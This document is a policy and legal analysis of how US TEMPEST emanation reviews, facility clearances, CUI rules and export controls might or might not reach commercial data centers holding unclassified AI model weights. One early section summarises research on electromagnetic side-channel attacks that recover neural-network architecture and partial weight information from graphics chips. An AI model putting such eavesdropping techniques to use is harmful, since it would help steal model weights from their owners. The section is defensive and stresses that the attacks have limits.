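# How US government TEMPEST review could reach commercial AI data centers that hold unclassified model weights

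## What an emanation review is, and why unclassified model weights fall outside it

TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study and control of compromising emanations. All electronic equipment gives off unintended signals, such as radio waves from a chip or small voltage changes on a power cable. Most of these signals are useless to an outsider, but some are compromising, which means they reveal the information the equipment is processing if someone intercepts and analyzes them. NSTISS's *RED/BLACK Installation Guidance* (1995), a manual from the interagency body that then set security policy for sensitive government communications and computers, closely matches this wording.

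An emanation review assesses whether an eavesdropper could exploit a site's emanations and which countermeasures, if any, the risk justifies. Federal agencies use several names for this procedure, and "emanation review" is a neutral one. NAVFAC Far East (2024), a regional office of the Navy's construction command, calls it a "TEMPEST Countermeasure Review" in a briefing. Agencies built the procedure to protect classified information.

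Foreign governments might want the weights of a frontier AI model as badly as they want many classified files. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, often many billions of them, and they make up most of the trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. The companies that develop frontier models, or labs for short, keep the weights in commercial data centers, and the weights are usually not classified.

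### What a leak from an AI chip looks like

In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) used an antenna to work out the structure of neural networks running on computers up to 6 meters away, including through walls. They tested five models of high-end consumer graphics chip. In their scenario, an attacker posing as maintenance staff walks down the corridor outside an AI company's office with the receiver in a backpack.

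The memory clocks and voltage regulators on a graphics chip constantly radiate signals at fairly steady frequencies. Each layer of a neural network reads and writes memory in its own pattern, which changes the strength of those signals from moment to moment. The researchers trained software on recordings of known networks and tested it on recordings of unknown ones. It identified the number and types of layers with 97.6% accuracy, and the settings of each layer with 94.0%.

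This attack recovers a model's architecture but not its weights, which are much harder to recover. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) placed an antenna 100 centimeters from a consumer graphics card, with a pane of glass between them, while the card ran a small language model from Meta. They could detect traces of individual weights in the signal. To recover a weight, they assumed that the attacker already knew the first seven weights in a group and had to pick the eighth from 5,106 candidates. Even then, they needed 2 million recordings to bring the right value near the top of the ranking. Without the seven known weights, they estimated that the attacker would have to search up to 44 bits per weight (about 18 trillion combinations), under assumptions about the inputs that do not normally hold for language models. They conclude that exploiting the distant leak is not yet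 practical and that metal shielding would stop it.

The published evidence therefore supports concern about weights more than alarm. Both teams made their long-range measurements on consumer cards, and a hall with thousands of server chips running side by side is a different and probably noisier target. It is not publicly known what an intelligence service could do with better antennas and more time. A reviewer with access to classified threat information is supposed to make that judgment.

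### How a review runs

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical security* provision (32 CFR 2001.51), each agency head determines whether TEMPEST countermeasures are necessary to keep others from exploiting classified information by technical means. The agency head "may" then follow a national instruction on facilities.

The U.S. Air Force instruction *Emission Security* (2007, amended 2009) gives the fullest public account of the steps in a review. Other agencies use different forms and titles. Under the instruction, a unit that intends to process classified information must contact the information assurance office on its base before it picks a room, starts a design or buys equipment. That office does a desk assessment to decide whether the threat is serious enough to go further. If it is, the office carries out a countermeasures review, a technical evaluation of the site that identifies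 its weaknesses, sets out the countermeasures it needs and looks for the cheapest way to apply them.

The result then goes to a Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority (CTTA), a government employee appointed by a department, who must validate it. The Air Force says validation is needed because some countermeasures are expensive, as is installing them in some buildings. An Air Force CTTA needs three continuous years of technical experience, including at least one year evaluating working facilities, and must complete threat training, which nobody can waive.

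After validation, the user installs whatever the review requires. The base office then inspects the work and certifies the system before any classified processing begins. Processing without these steps is a reportable security incident unless a waiver applies. The office reassesses at least every three years, and sooner if the threat or the classification level changes. A company enters the process through its government customer. The base office that the contract supports reviews and approves the countermeasures for the contractor's building, and the command above that office concurs or objects.

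An older Defense Department control, which STIG Viewer reproduces, names four factors that bear on the outcome: the location of the systems and how near the threat is, the volume of information, its sensitivity, and physical control of the site. ODNI's *SCIF TEMPEST Checklist*, a form from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for rooms that hold intelligence material, gives an idea of what those factors mean in practice. The site's security staff have to provide:

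- distances in meters from the building to the edge of the controlled area, in each direction;
- any space within 100 meters that foreign nationals occupy or foreign companies control, and the names of neighbors on the floors above and below;
- every cable, power line, pipe and air duct that leaves the room, since metal can carry a signal out;
- existing shielding and filters, wall materials and windows;
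- the share of information at each level, from unclassified to Top Secret.

Much of this depends on inspectable space, the zone around the equipment where eavesdropping is impractical or the site's owner has legal authority to find and remove a listening device. NSTISS's 1995 guidance sorts facilities by whether they have less than 20 meters of inspectable space, 20 to 100 meters, or more than 100 meters, and sorts equipment into three classes, from quiet to noisy. Its warning about possible TEMPEST hazards applies only to the noisier equipment in facilities with 100 meters or less. A data center on a large fenced campus might well have more than 100 meters, although its power feeds and cooling pipes would still need attention.

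A review can end with no action if the desk assessment finds too little threat to justify a full review, or if the full review finds that the building and the distance around it already provide enough protection. A Defense Department checklist of June 2026, available as STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026), applies TEMPEST considerations to every site outside the continental United States but only to "select" sites inside it. Many classified sites inside it presumably need no countermeasures. Where a site does need them, the 1995 guidance limits the work to the measures that the CTTA specifies and warns against committing funds before the CTTA concurs, because guessing leads to needless expense or to gaps in protection.

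A review can also end in a middle result, a waiver. In the Air Force process, a temporary waiver lasts one year, and the user can renew it twice while fixing the problem. Only a CTTA can waive a countermeasure permanently, on grounds such as a very low volume of classified information or disproportionate cost.

### Review, countermeasure, accreditation

Discussions of AI security tend to call all of these TEMPEST. The differences matter for the legal routes because a law or contract could require any one of them without the others.

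A review is a judgment about a particular place. A countermeasure is a physical or practical step that reduces usable emanations. IEEE's overview *Tempest / Data Security* groups the options as shielding, filtering and distance. A lab could add a countermeasure, such as lining a room with metal, without anyone's permission, but without a review it might spend money shielding the wrong wall.

Accreditation is formal approval of either equipment or a site or system. A model of computer or cable is accredited when it passes a laboratory test. A site or system is accredited when a responsible official accepts the remaining risk and authorizes operation. Bad wiring can leave a site insecure even if its equipment is certified. Ordinary commercial equipment can be acceptable if the nearest place to put an antenna is far enough away.

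### The governing documents, and who can read them

Three documents matter most. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which replaced the 1995 body, issues the first two.

CNSS Policy 300, the *National Policy on Control of Compromising Emanations*, is the top-level rule. It and its implementing instructions require a CTTA to review certain systems and facilities that process national security information. Other rules refer to it. CNSS's policy on wireless devices, for instance, requires a CTTA review "in accordance with" Policy 300 before an agency installs such equipment in the facilities it covers. CNSS Instruction 7000, *TEMPEST Countermeasures for Facilities*, implements Policy 300 for buildings and succeeds the instruction that the federal regulation invites agency heads to follow. The editions in use date from April and May 2004, with later amendments, and the June 2026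 checklist still cites both documents.

The third, NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92, is a method for testing equipment. NSTISS's *Compromising Emanations Laboratory Test Requirements, Electromagnetics* (1992) covers how a laboratory measures the emanations of an individual device, with radiated signals measured at a standard distance of one meter. It has three levels. Level I is acceptable at the equipment level for both radiated and conducted signals, while Levels II and III rely on a protected environment around the device. The text excludes facilities, so a company cannot keep a promise to "build its data center to TEMPEST/1-92." The standard is still in use. DFARS's *Compromising emanations* (2025), part of the Defense Department's purchasing rules, cites it as the example of an established national TEMPEST standard.

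Access to the TEMPEST documents is an obstacle. Instruction 7000 is Confidential, the lowest of the three classification levels. TEMPEST/1-92 is also Confidential. The National Security Agency released a copy in 1999 under the Freedom of Information Act, but it blacked out about half of the 172 pages, including the emission limits an engineer would need. The status of Policy 300 is less clear from public lists. NSTISS marked an earlier edition Confidential in 1995, while the U.S. Air Force lists the 2004 edition with no marking.

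Contractors get these documents by asking their government agency or contracting officer. Only US citizens who hold final government clearances can access TEMPEST/1-92. A lab with no relevant contract has no contracting officer to ask. Even a lab that has one could not show the limits in TEMPEST/1-92 to hardware engineers who are foreign nationals.

### PE-19, the control that no baseline selects

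The government also has a public rule on emanations. It appears in SP 800-53, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalog from which federal agencies choose security controls for their systems. Control PE-19, "Information Leakage", calls for protecting a system against leakage through electromagnetic emanations. According to the accompanying discussion, the choice of measures depends on the system's security category and the organization's policies and risk tolerance.

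PE-19 has one enhancement, PE-19(1), which is an optional stricter version. It requires protection in line with national emissions security policies, "based on the security category or classification of the information" (CSF Tools, *PE-19(1): National Emissions Policies and Procedures*). Those policies include the former TEMPEST policies. PE-19 itself sets a goal without giving a lab a method for meeting it. The policies behind PE-19(1) provide a method, but the lab may not be allowed to read them.

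Agencies start from a baseline, a preselected set of the catalog's controls for systems of low, moderate or high impact, with a further set for privacy. None of the four sets in NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B) includes PE-19 or PE-19(1). NIST lets each organization decide whether it needs controls that are not in a baseline. An agency can therefore run an unclassified system at the high baseline, where a breach could be catastrophic, and never consider emanations. Organizations outside the federal government that use the catalog can also skip the control. For example, the *PE-19* page of Tarleton State University, a public university in Texas, marks it as discretionary.

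National security systems follow a separate selection document, CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), which builds on NIST's. *PE-19(1) Information Leakage*, from the unofficial third-party catalog myctrl.tools, lists the enhancement at Impact Level 6 in the Defense Department's cloud rules, the level for information classified up to Secret. If that listing is right, here too the control applies based on classification.

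### Where the weights drop out

In the Air Force's process, the user first determines whether the system will process classified information. If a lab runs its own models on its own hardware, the answer is no and the process ends. The weights' commercial or strategic value does not make them classified. Information can be classified only if the government owns, produces or controls it, and weights that a company develops with its own money normally meet none of these conditions.

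The government has accepted that some unclassified data can deserve TEMPEST protection. The U.S. Air Force's program aims to protect classified and, "in some instances, unclassified but sensitive information", and spells out those instances in a manual classified Secret. NSTISS's 1992 test method covers some sensitive information as well as classified material, under a statute that concerns intelligence and military systems. But the Air Force instruction applies to systems that handle Defense Department information, and the statute behind the test method concerns the government's own activities, so neither exception gives an agency a reason to inspect a private company's data center.

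The gap is a matter of authority, since metal shielding works the same way whatever the data's legal status. A lab can buy the shielding and write PE-19 into its own security plan. But it cannot hire a CTTA, who is by definition a government employee, or see the threat information it would need to judge whether the shielding was worth buying. For either, it needs a government body with a reason to send a CTTA, and the most familiar reason is a contract that involves classified work.

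## Facility clearances under the industrial security rule

A company that does classified work for the US government has to join the National Industrial Security Program, which protects classified information held by private companies. The program's rules are in the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which was long a Defense Department manual and is now part of the Code of Federal Regulations. Its stated policy is that contractors should protect classified information as well as the executive branch does. Agencies review some of their own sites for emanations, so a lab that does classified work should expect them to raise the issue.

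The cognizant security agencies are the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles the day-to-day work on defense contracts, and other agencies can arrange to use it too.

### Getting cleared

A lab cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A contracting agency or an already cleared company has to sponsor it, and can do so only when the lab must have access to classified information to take part in a contract, which can be as early as the bidding. A lab could therefore enter the clearance system by selling directly to an agency, or by supplying a model to a cleared defense contractor or cloud company.

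The industrial security rule in the Code of Federal Regulations covers ordinary purchases, licenses, grants, and cooperative research and development agreements, in which a federal laboratory contributes staff or equipment but no money. A joint project to test a model could fall under the rule if it involved classified information.

DCSA then decides whether the company is eligible for a facility clearance. The clearance applies to the company, and approval of a particular room comes later. The company must exist under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, have a record of lawful business dealings and keep enough cleared employees to run a security program. DCSA can also refuse a company it judges to be an unacceptable risk to national security.

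Foreign ownership could be the hardest part of getting a facility clearance for a lab with international investors. The company reports its foreign interests on Standard Form 328. DCSA then considers whether a foreign interest has the power to direct the company in a way that could expose classified information or harm the contract. Loans and foreign income can matter as well as shares.

The remedy depends on how much control the foreign investor has. If the investor has no right to a board seat, a board resolution that excludes it from classified matters may be enough. If it has a right to a seat but does not control the company, DCSA may ask for a security control agreement, which puts at least one cleared US citizen on the board as an outside director. An investor that effectively controls the company may need a special security agreement, which denies it a board majority and can restrict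 the company's access to the most sensitive categories of information. The investor can instead transfer its voting rights to cleared US citizens.

The lab must also appoint a senior management official, a facility security officer and an official to guard against insider threats, though one person can hold more than one of these posts. They must hold personal clearances at the same level as the lab's facility clearance and, barring exceptional circumstances, be US citizens. DCSA can also require other influential people, such as directors and large shareholders, to get clearances, or let the board formally exclude them from access to classified information.

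The senior management official must consider classified threat reporting when making security decisions, and might learn from it whether foreign intelligence services intercept emanations from computers like the lab's. But the official can share the details only with cleared people who need them for classified work. The engineers who design the lab's commercial data centers would not normally qualify.

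The regulation sets no deadline for DCSA's decision, so a lab cannot count on a clearance by a given date. A prime contractor that wants to use an uncleared subcontractor has to allow enough lead time. If the clearance comes too late for that contract, DCSA keeps processing it as long as the company did not cause the delay, has a reasonable chance of winning a classified subcontract, and may enter classified negotiations within 12 months. DCSA can also, at its sole discretion, grant an interim clearance while its investigations continue.

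A lab can keep the cleared part of its business small. It could put its government work in a subsidiary, because DCSA processes a parent and its subsidiary separately, and the parent needs a clearance only if DCSA decides it does. A contracting agency can also request a limited clearance for one narrowly defined contract if it shows a compelling need and formally accepts the risk. Both arrangements would suit a company that wants defense revenue without government security rules across its research staff, and both would leave less of the company within reach of an emanation review.

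### From the contract to a working computer

The contracting agency sets the security terms of a classified contract in a contract security classification specification, usually on DD Form 254. The specification must identify the classified information that needs protection, and the contractor must follow the specification. DCSA may let the contractor advise on the wording, so the drafting stage is probably the best time for a lab to ask about emanations.

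A company with a facility clearance needs separate approval from DCSA to keep classified material on its premises. The Code of Federal Regulations allows storage in approved safes, in vaults built to a federal standard, or in open storage areas, which are rooms built to federal specifications where classified material can be kept outside a safe. Racks of AI servers do not fit in a safe, so a lab would need a vault or an open storage area. If the open storage area has a raised floor, as many data centers do, the lab needs procedures to ensure that the floor is structurally sound. DCSA must also approve any alarm system the storage rules require before installation.

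Each computer system then needs its own authorization before it can process anything classified. After preparatory work, the lab rates the system by the harm a breach would do. Unless the contract sets different ratings, they start at moderate for confidentiality and low for integrity and availability. The lab chooses security controls to match, adjusts them for local risks, installs them, tests them and certifies the result to DCSA. A DCSA official decides whether to authorize the system, and the lab monitors it from then on.

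This is routine work for the agency. DCSA's page *NISP Cybersecurity Office (NCSO)* reports that the office, which runs the process, has about 6,000 classified contractor systems on its register. Its security specialists work from 26 field locations. Their visits are not emanation reviews, which require a CTTA.

### The old TEMPEST section and what replaced it

The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (1995) had a short TEMPEST section, which allowed countermeasures only in proportion to the threat of emanations being intercepted and the damage that would follow. The contracting agency had to put any requirement in writing and, for sites in the United States, get the cognizant security agency's approval before imposing it. A contractor could not pass TEMPEST requirements to a subcontractor unless both agencies approved. The double approval presumably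 stopped contracting officers from ordering shielding out of habit.

The government was responsible for assessing the threat and the site's vulnerability. On request, the contractor had to state the classification of the material, exactly where it would process the material, and whom to contact at the site.

A contractor could charge the full cost of countermeasures directly to the contract, but only if the contracting agency had imposed them. The Department of Defense treated shielding and shielded equipment as extreme measures, and advised the contracting agency to supply them itself when they were essential. A company that chose on its own to shield a commercial building would have had no contract to which it could charge the cost.

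The regulation replaced the manual on February 24, 2021, according to DCSA. The words "TEMPEST" and "emanations" do not appear in it. It refers contractors to the federal provisions on storing, copying, sending and destroying classified material, but not to the neighboring 32 CFR 2001.51, under which agency heads decide on TEMPEST countermeasures.

Contractors can still face TEMPEST requirements. An agency head remains responsible for classified information after it goes to a contractor, and the agency can write a TEMPEST requirement into the contract. The DD Form 254 probably has a line for it. The Air Force's process, for example, covers contractors' buildings, and defense contracts can include a clause on emanations. But there is no longer a single public text setting out for contractors who decides, who assesses the threat and who pays.

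TEMPEST review could also reach contractors through system authorization. DCSA has to base its guidance to contractors on federal documents that include NIST's catalog of controls, in which PE-19 covers leakage through emanations. The *Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency Assessment and Authorization Process Manual* (2020) drew on the catalog's fourth revision and on the CNSS document for choosing controls on national security systems. It also noted the government's right to impose any safeguard it believes necessary to prevent unauthorized access to classified information. That right is broad enough to support an emanation review even if no listed control calls for one.

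NIST's baselines leave PE-19 out, and it is hard to tell from outside whether DCSA adds it. DCSA has replaced its public manual with an assessment and authorization guide, which it distributes through the online system where contractors manage their authorizations, or by email on request. A lab considering classified work should ask for a copy before it designs a room, because moving a wall or a power line later costs more.

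Some contractors may also be inspected against the June 2026 Defense Department checklist. DCSA teams inspect contractor systems connected to the Defense Department's classified networks, and they may well use this checklist. In STIG Viewer's copy of the procedure, an inspector first determines from the site's location and the classification level whether TEMPEST countermeasures are required. If they are, the inspector asks to see the TEMPEST assessment and verifies that a CTTA conducted it.

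A review is more likely when the work is more sensitive. The Code of Federal Regulations has a supplement for especially sensitive categories, including intelligence information and special access programs, which are classified programs with extra limits on who may take part. Requirements in these categories exceed the ordinary standard and bind the company through its contract. Contractors with intelligence information must also follow the intelligence community's own directives and standards, and rooms that hold it come with a TEMPEST checklist. A lab that handles only Secret reports in a building with plenty of space around it might never deal with a CTTA.

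The regulation has no equivalent to the old promise of direct reimbursement, so a lab should settle in the contract who pays for an emanation review and any work that follows. For the special categories, the regulation advises a contractor that is unsure what a program requires to consult the program security officer and the contracting officer before spending program money, which is sensible advice for TEMPEST work generally.

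### Whether a clearance reaches the rest of the company

A contract is a classified contract only if the contractor and its employees need access to classified information to perform it. Under section 117.17, a subcontract that does not require such access is not a classified contract, and any terms in it about controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive government information that is not classified, fall outside the regulation. Under section 117.18, a contractor's unclassified systems that hold CUI must meet the contract's requirements but not the NISPOM. A cluster that trains a commercial model and holds no government information is even further outside the regulation's scope.

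During a security visit, DCSA can check how a cleared company protects CUI, but only if a classified contract includes CUI terms and DCSA has already told the company which criteria it will use.

DCSA's power to inspect contractors would not let it order shielding for an uncleared training hall that held no classified documents. A lawyer arguing for a wider reach would start with that power, because DCSA's security reviews can be unannounced and may subject "all areas and receptacles under the control of the contractor" to examination. Read literally, that includes the hall. But the purpose of a review is to verify that the contractor is protecting classified information and following the regulation. An inspector might walk through the hall to look for stray classified documents, but if there were none, the inspector would have no standard to apply to the hall's emanations.

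The regulation also applies to contracts that do not require classified knowledge if reasonable physical measures cannot keep the workers from seeing or hearing classified information. This might cover a maintenance firm working beside a classified room. However, the test mentions only sight and hearing, and the information at risk must already be classified.

Some duties do follow a cleared company to its uncleared sites:

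- It has to report possible espionage at any of its locations to the FBI and notify its cognizant security agency. If guards found a hidden receiver by the fence of an uncleared data center, a cleared lab would have to report it.
- If it has a foreign owner, it may have to give DCSA a detailed description of its networks, showing which ones it shares with that owner.
- After a reportable cyber incident, a cleared defense contractor has to give the Defense Department access to equipment on request, but only so that the department can find out whether an intruder took information made by or for it.

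The government would learn more about a lab's commercial sites through these duties than it otherwise would, but the duties do not authorize it to set emanation requirements there.

A cleared lab might try to bring its own weights under the regulation. A contractor that develops information outside a classified contract and believes it should be classified must protect it as though it were, mark it as awaiting a decision, and send it to an interested agency. A lab that did this with its weights could hardly keep serving customers while it waited, because it would have to keep the weights on authorized systems and away from uncleared staff. The request should also fail for an ordinary commercial model, because the information must incorporate classified information that the contractor has already had access to, as well as meet the usual test of government ownership, production or control.

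### A cleared room and an uncleared campus

Suppose a defense agency hires a lab to adapt the lab's model to Secret reports. The lab sets up one room with a few racks of servers at its headquarters. Its main training campus is in another state and does no classified work.

The agency sponsors the lab, and DCSA looks into its investors and clears its senior managers. On the DD Form 254, the agency identifies the reports as Secret and, if it sees a risk, sets a TEMPEST requirement. A CTTA then reviews the room and might find that distance already gives enough protection, call for filters on the power lines, or, in a bad location, require shielding. DCSA approves the room for storage and authorizes the servers.

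The lab copies its model weights onto those servers and trains the copy further on the Secret reports. The adapted weights would probably be classified, because language models can memorize passages from their training text and, under the regulation, classified information generated in a new form is also classified. Any shielding on the room now protects both the reports and the adapted copy.

The original weights, the lab's main asset, are still unclassified and still on the campus, which has had no TEMPEST review. A foreign intelligence service that wanted the commercial model could target the campus instead of the shielded room, so reviewing the room does not protect those weights.

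Putting the cleared room on the campus would help only a little. The reviewer would then examine some of the surrounding halls as a possible danger to the room, because a cable from the room might run through them or an eavesdropper might stand in them. The commercial servers in those halls would get protection only by accident, for instance if the agency and the lab secured a wider zone around the building.

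A review would cover the main cluster only if the lab ran classified work on it. DCSA would then have to authorize the whole cluster, the hall would have to meet the rules for storing classified material, and everyone with access would need a clearance and a work-related need for the information. Those terms could suit a cluster built for the government. A lab seems unlikely to accept them for machines that also train and serve its commercial models, especially if many of its researchers are foreign nationals. The regulation allows non-citizens access only rarely, when a specific contract urgently requires their scarce skills, and never to Top Secret information.

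Many labs rent data center space. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a lease or service agreement counts as a classified subcontract if performing it requires access to classified information. A landlord would therefore need its own clearance only if its staff had to work inside the cleared area with access to that information. The tenant's clearance would not give DCSA general oversight of the rest of the building.

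The arrangement is also temporary. After the contract ends, the lab can normally keep copies of the government's material for two years, unless the agency objects or approves a longer period. DCSA can end the clearance once the lab no longer needs classified information. The filters and metal walls would stay in place, but the legal reason to reassess them would no longer apply.

### The Homeland Security program for infrastructure companies

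A lab without a classified contract may still be able to see classified threat information. Executive Order 13691 lets the Secretary of Homeland Security clear people at private companies and share classified information with them to improve the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as power and communications systems. Section 117.22 covers this program, called the classified critical infrastructure protection program. The secretary decides who takes part, and could conceivably include a frontier lab or the company that runs its data centers.

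Approval under this program is not equivalent to a facility clearance, and other agencies cannot accept it as one. The regulation does not give a reason, but the two serve different purposes. A company gets a facility clearance because it needs classified information to meet a government requirement, and it runs its own security program under its own cleared officers. The infrastructure program exists to share warnings, and the Department of Homeland Security takes on much of the security officer's role. A participating lab that later wanted defense work would still need a sponsor and a separate eligibility decision.

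Through the program, an uncleared lab might learn from a briefing whether foreign services are trying to intercept emanations from data centers, if officials count that as a cybersecurity threat. The program would not bring a CTTA to the site or require the lab to act, and the lab would pay for any countermeasures itself.

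## Controlled unclassified information rules

The controlled unclassified information (CUI) program sets the rules for protecting information that the government controls but does not classify, such as tax records and technical drawings of military equipment. The program might seem to suit model weights. If weights were CUI, an agency would have a legal reason to ask how a lab protects them.

*Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (eCFR, 2016), Part 2002 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, binds executive agencies directly. Its rules apply to a company only through an agreement, such as a contract, grant or license, so a lab that has signed nothing with the government has no duties under them.

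### What counts as CUI, and who decides

Information has to pass two tests to be CUI. First, the government must create or possess it, or someone else must create or possess it for the government. Second, a law, regulation or government-wide policy must require or permit agencies to control it. An agency head's general authority to manage risk does not satisfy the second test, so an official who thinks a set of weights is dangerous cannot make it CUI for that reason alone. Indirect wording can satisfy the test, such as a statute that exempts a kind of information from public disclosure.

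The National Archives runs the CUI program through its Information Security Oversight Office. It approves the CUI categories and publishes them in an online registry, with the law or policy behind each one. Agencies can use only those categories.

An agency must then make or approve the decision about whether a particular file belongs in a category. Contractors mark and protect CUI as their contracts require, but *What Is CUI?*, a guide from the security vendor Petronella Tech, explains that designation is a federal function. A lab could not label its own commercial weights CUI in the hope of government help, because marking information that does not qualify can be misuse of CUI.

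The program divides information into CUI Basic and CUI Specified. Information is CUI Basic if the underlying law calls for protection without specifying how, and agencies then apply a uniform set of controls. It is CUI Specified if the law sets out some or all of the controls. Agencies follow those controls and generally use the Basic ones for whatever the law leaves open. Specified controls may be stricter than Basic ones or merely different.

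A law or regulation could include an emanation review among the required controls for a CUI category, and holders of CUI in that category would then have to arrange one. No such provision appears to exist for model weights, and even a new category would not cover weights that fail the first test.

### The exclusion for private information

*The Government Contractor* (2024), a legal newsletter, suggests that the easiest way to understand CUI is to learn what is not CUI. The definition excludes information that a private body keeps in its own systems if it did not come from an agency and nobody created or possessed it for one. Most cases involving AI labs depend on this exclusion. The NISPOM uses the same wording in eCFR's *Acronyms and Definitions*, so getting a facility clearance does not change whether the exclusion applies.

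If a lab gives an agency a copy of its model weights for safety testing, the laws that protect trade secrets from disclosure would probably make the agency's copy CUI. The agency would then have to protect that copy to a federal standard. The lab's own copy would still be private information on a private system.

### Four sets of weights

Weights that a lab trains with private money are not CUI, however valuable they are. Selling access to an agency does not change that, because the lab did not make the model for the government. The documents that agency staff feed into the model may well be CUI, and the lab would then have to protect the systems that hold them.

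Suppose an agency pays a lab to fine-tune a copy of the lab's model on maintenance records that are CUI. The exclusion does not apply to the adapted weights, because the lab makes them for the agency. Whether they pass the second test is less clear, since the regulation does not mention models. It does cover "re-use", which means incorporating, restating or paraphrasing CUI in a new document, and it defines a document broadly enough to include electronic data of any kind. A model that can recite the records arguably contains them, so a cautious agency would treat the adapted weights as CUI. The lab could object if it could show that nobody can recover the records from the weights, and it would have a much easier case if the agency's data had been public all along.

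The original weights stay outside the program. Some fine-tuning methods store the changes in a small separate file, and the agency might then designate only that file. The server would have to load the original model to use the file, so controls on the server would also protect that copy of the model.

If a lab trains a model under a federal contract that calls for the weights, it creates them for the government, so they pass the first test, but they can still fail the second. A model that forecasts crop yields for the Department of Agriculture might fit no category in the registry, which would make it "uncontrolled unclassified information". A model that designs radar for the Defense Department is more likely to count as controlled technical information, a category for technical information with a military or space use.

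Federal funding alone does not determine whether model weights are controlled unclassified information. If a lab trains a general model with its own funds and uses a grant for one experiment on it, the lab and the agency could disagree about whether the lab created any of the weights "for" the agency. The answer would probably depend on the wording of the grant.

An export license requirement does not by itself turn privately trained weights into CUI, even though the CUI registry has a category for export-controlled information. An export control can satisfy the second test, but weights that a lab made for itself and keeps on its own systems still fail the first.

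### The export status of weights in late 2026

In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports of commercial technology, created classification 4E091 for model weights as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the classification covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Exporters would have needed a license for every destination unless an exception applied.

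The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced the rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would not, and formally rescinded the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists 4E091 among the provisions that BIS removed. There is now no export classification specifically for model weights.

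BIS can still act against a single company, at least for a time. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that required a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign staff, could access its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter relied on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation that lets BIS require a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

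Anthropic could not quickly block only foreign users, so it disabled the models for everyone. On June 26 the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. The department withdrew the controls entirely on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The head of BIS later told a House committee that the letter had not needed review by other agencies (S&P Global, 2026).

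The legal basis for the letter is doubtful. Mayer Brown says BIS has never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. BIS had also advised for years that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the letter struck down.

The episode matters here mainly because BIS could, in principle, require an emanation review as a condition of an export license. But the June letter was about who could use the models, and export rules generally restrict where technology goes, not how a company builds its data center. The letter also did not make the weights CUI while it was in force, because it did not change who had created them or for whom.

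### What CUI status would require

If a set of weights is CUI because a lab trained the model for the Defense Department, the main standard for protecting it on the lab's own systems is NIST's SP 800-171. Part 2002 requires agencies to use that standard for CUI Basic on contractors' own systems unless an agreement calls for protection above the moderate level.

Revision 2 of SP 800-171, which the Defense Department still enforces, has 110 requirements on matters such as passwords, encryption, staff training and visitor access, but none on compromising emanations. NIST drew the requirements from a short federal standard on minimum security and from its own moderate baseline, which leaves out PE-19, the emanation control.

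The closest requirement is to protect and monitor the building and its supporting infrastructure. NIST's discussion of it mentions locked wiring closets, cable conduits and sensors that detect wiretaps. Metal conduit might also weaken some stray signals, but the requirement is meant to prevent people from tampering with cables or tapping unencrypted traffic. An assessor would have no reason to ask how far a graphics chip's signals carry beyond the fence.

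SP 800-172 adds stricter requirements to protect CUI connected to critical programs or high-value assets from adversaries that include well-funded state hackers. None of the 35 requirements in the 2021 edition is in the physical protection family, although the focus on such adversaries makes SP 800-172 the more obvious place for an emanation control. The requirements cover measures such as isolating systems, hunting for intruders and misleading attackers. They bind a contractor only after an agency selects them in an agreement.

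The Defense Department applies SP 800-171 through a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012. The clause covers information in the CUI registry's categories if the department supplies it for the contract, or if the contractor develops, uses or stores it in support of the work. A contracting officer might argue that a lab's commercial model is covered because the lab uses it to perform the contract. This argument looks weak for a general-purpose model, because the information must also require protection under the law or policy behind a registry category, and Part 2002 excludes private information.

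Where the clause applies, the contractor must report a cyber incident within 72 hours, keep images of the affected systems for 90 days and pass the clause on to subcontractors that handle the covered information. The clause defines a cyber incident as actions taken through computer networks, so a lab that found an antenna aimed at its server hall might have nothing to report under it, although other duties could apply. The contractor must also add security measures beyond SP 800-171 when it reasonably determines that special circumstances call for them. A lab could add shielding for this reason, but the clause leaves that judgment to the lab and does not provide for a CTTA to help.

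### CMMC after the July 2026 pause

The Defense Department uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check that contractors have put in place the security measures they promised. Level 1 covers basic protection of ordinary contract information. Level 2 covers CUI and uses the 110 requirements of SP 800-171. Level 3 adds 24 requirements from SP 800-172 for the most sensitive CUI, and government assessors check them. CMMC takes its CUI requirements from those two documents, so it has no emanation control at any level.

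The second phase of the CMMC program would have required many contractors to pass an independent assessment from November 10, 2026. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reported that the department suspended that phase in July, partly because its own research suggested that many businesses would leave defense work. The first phase continues. The department can still require self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2, and contractors still have to protect CUI, according to Alspach's *CMMC* (2026).

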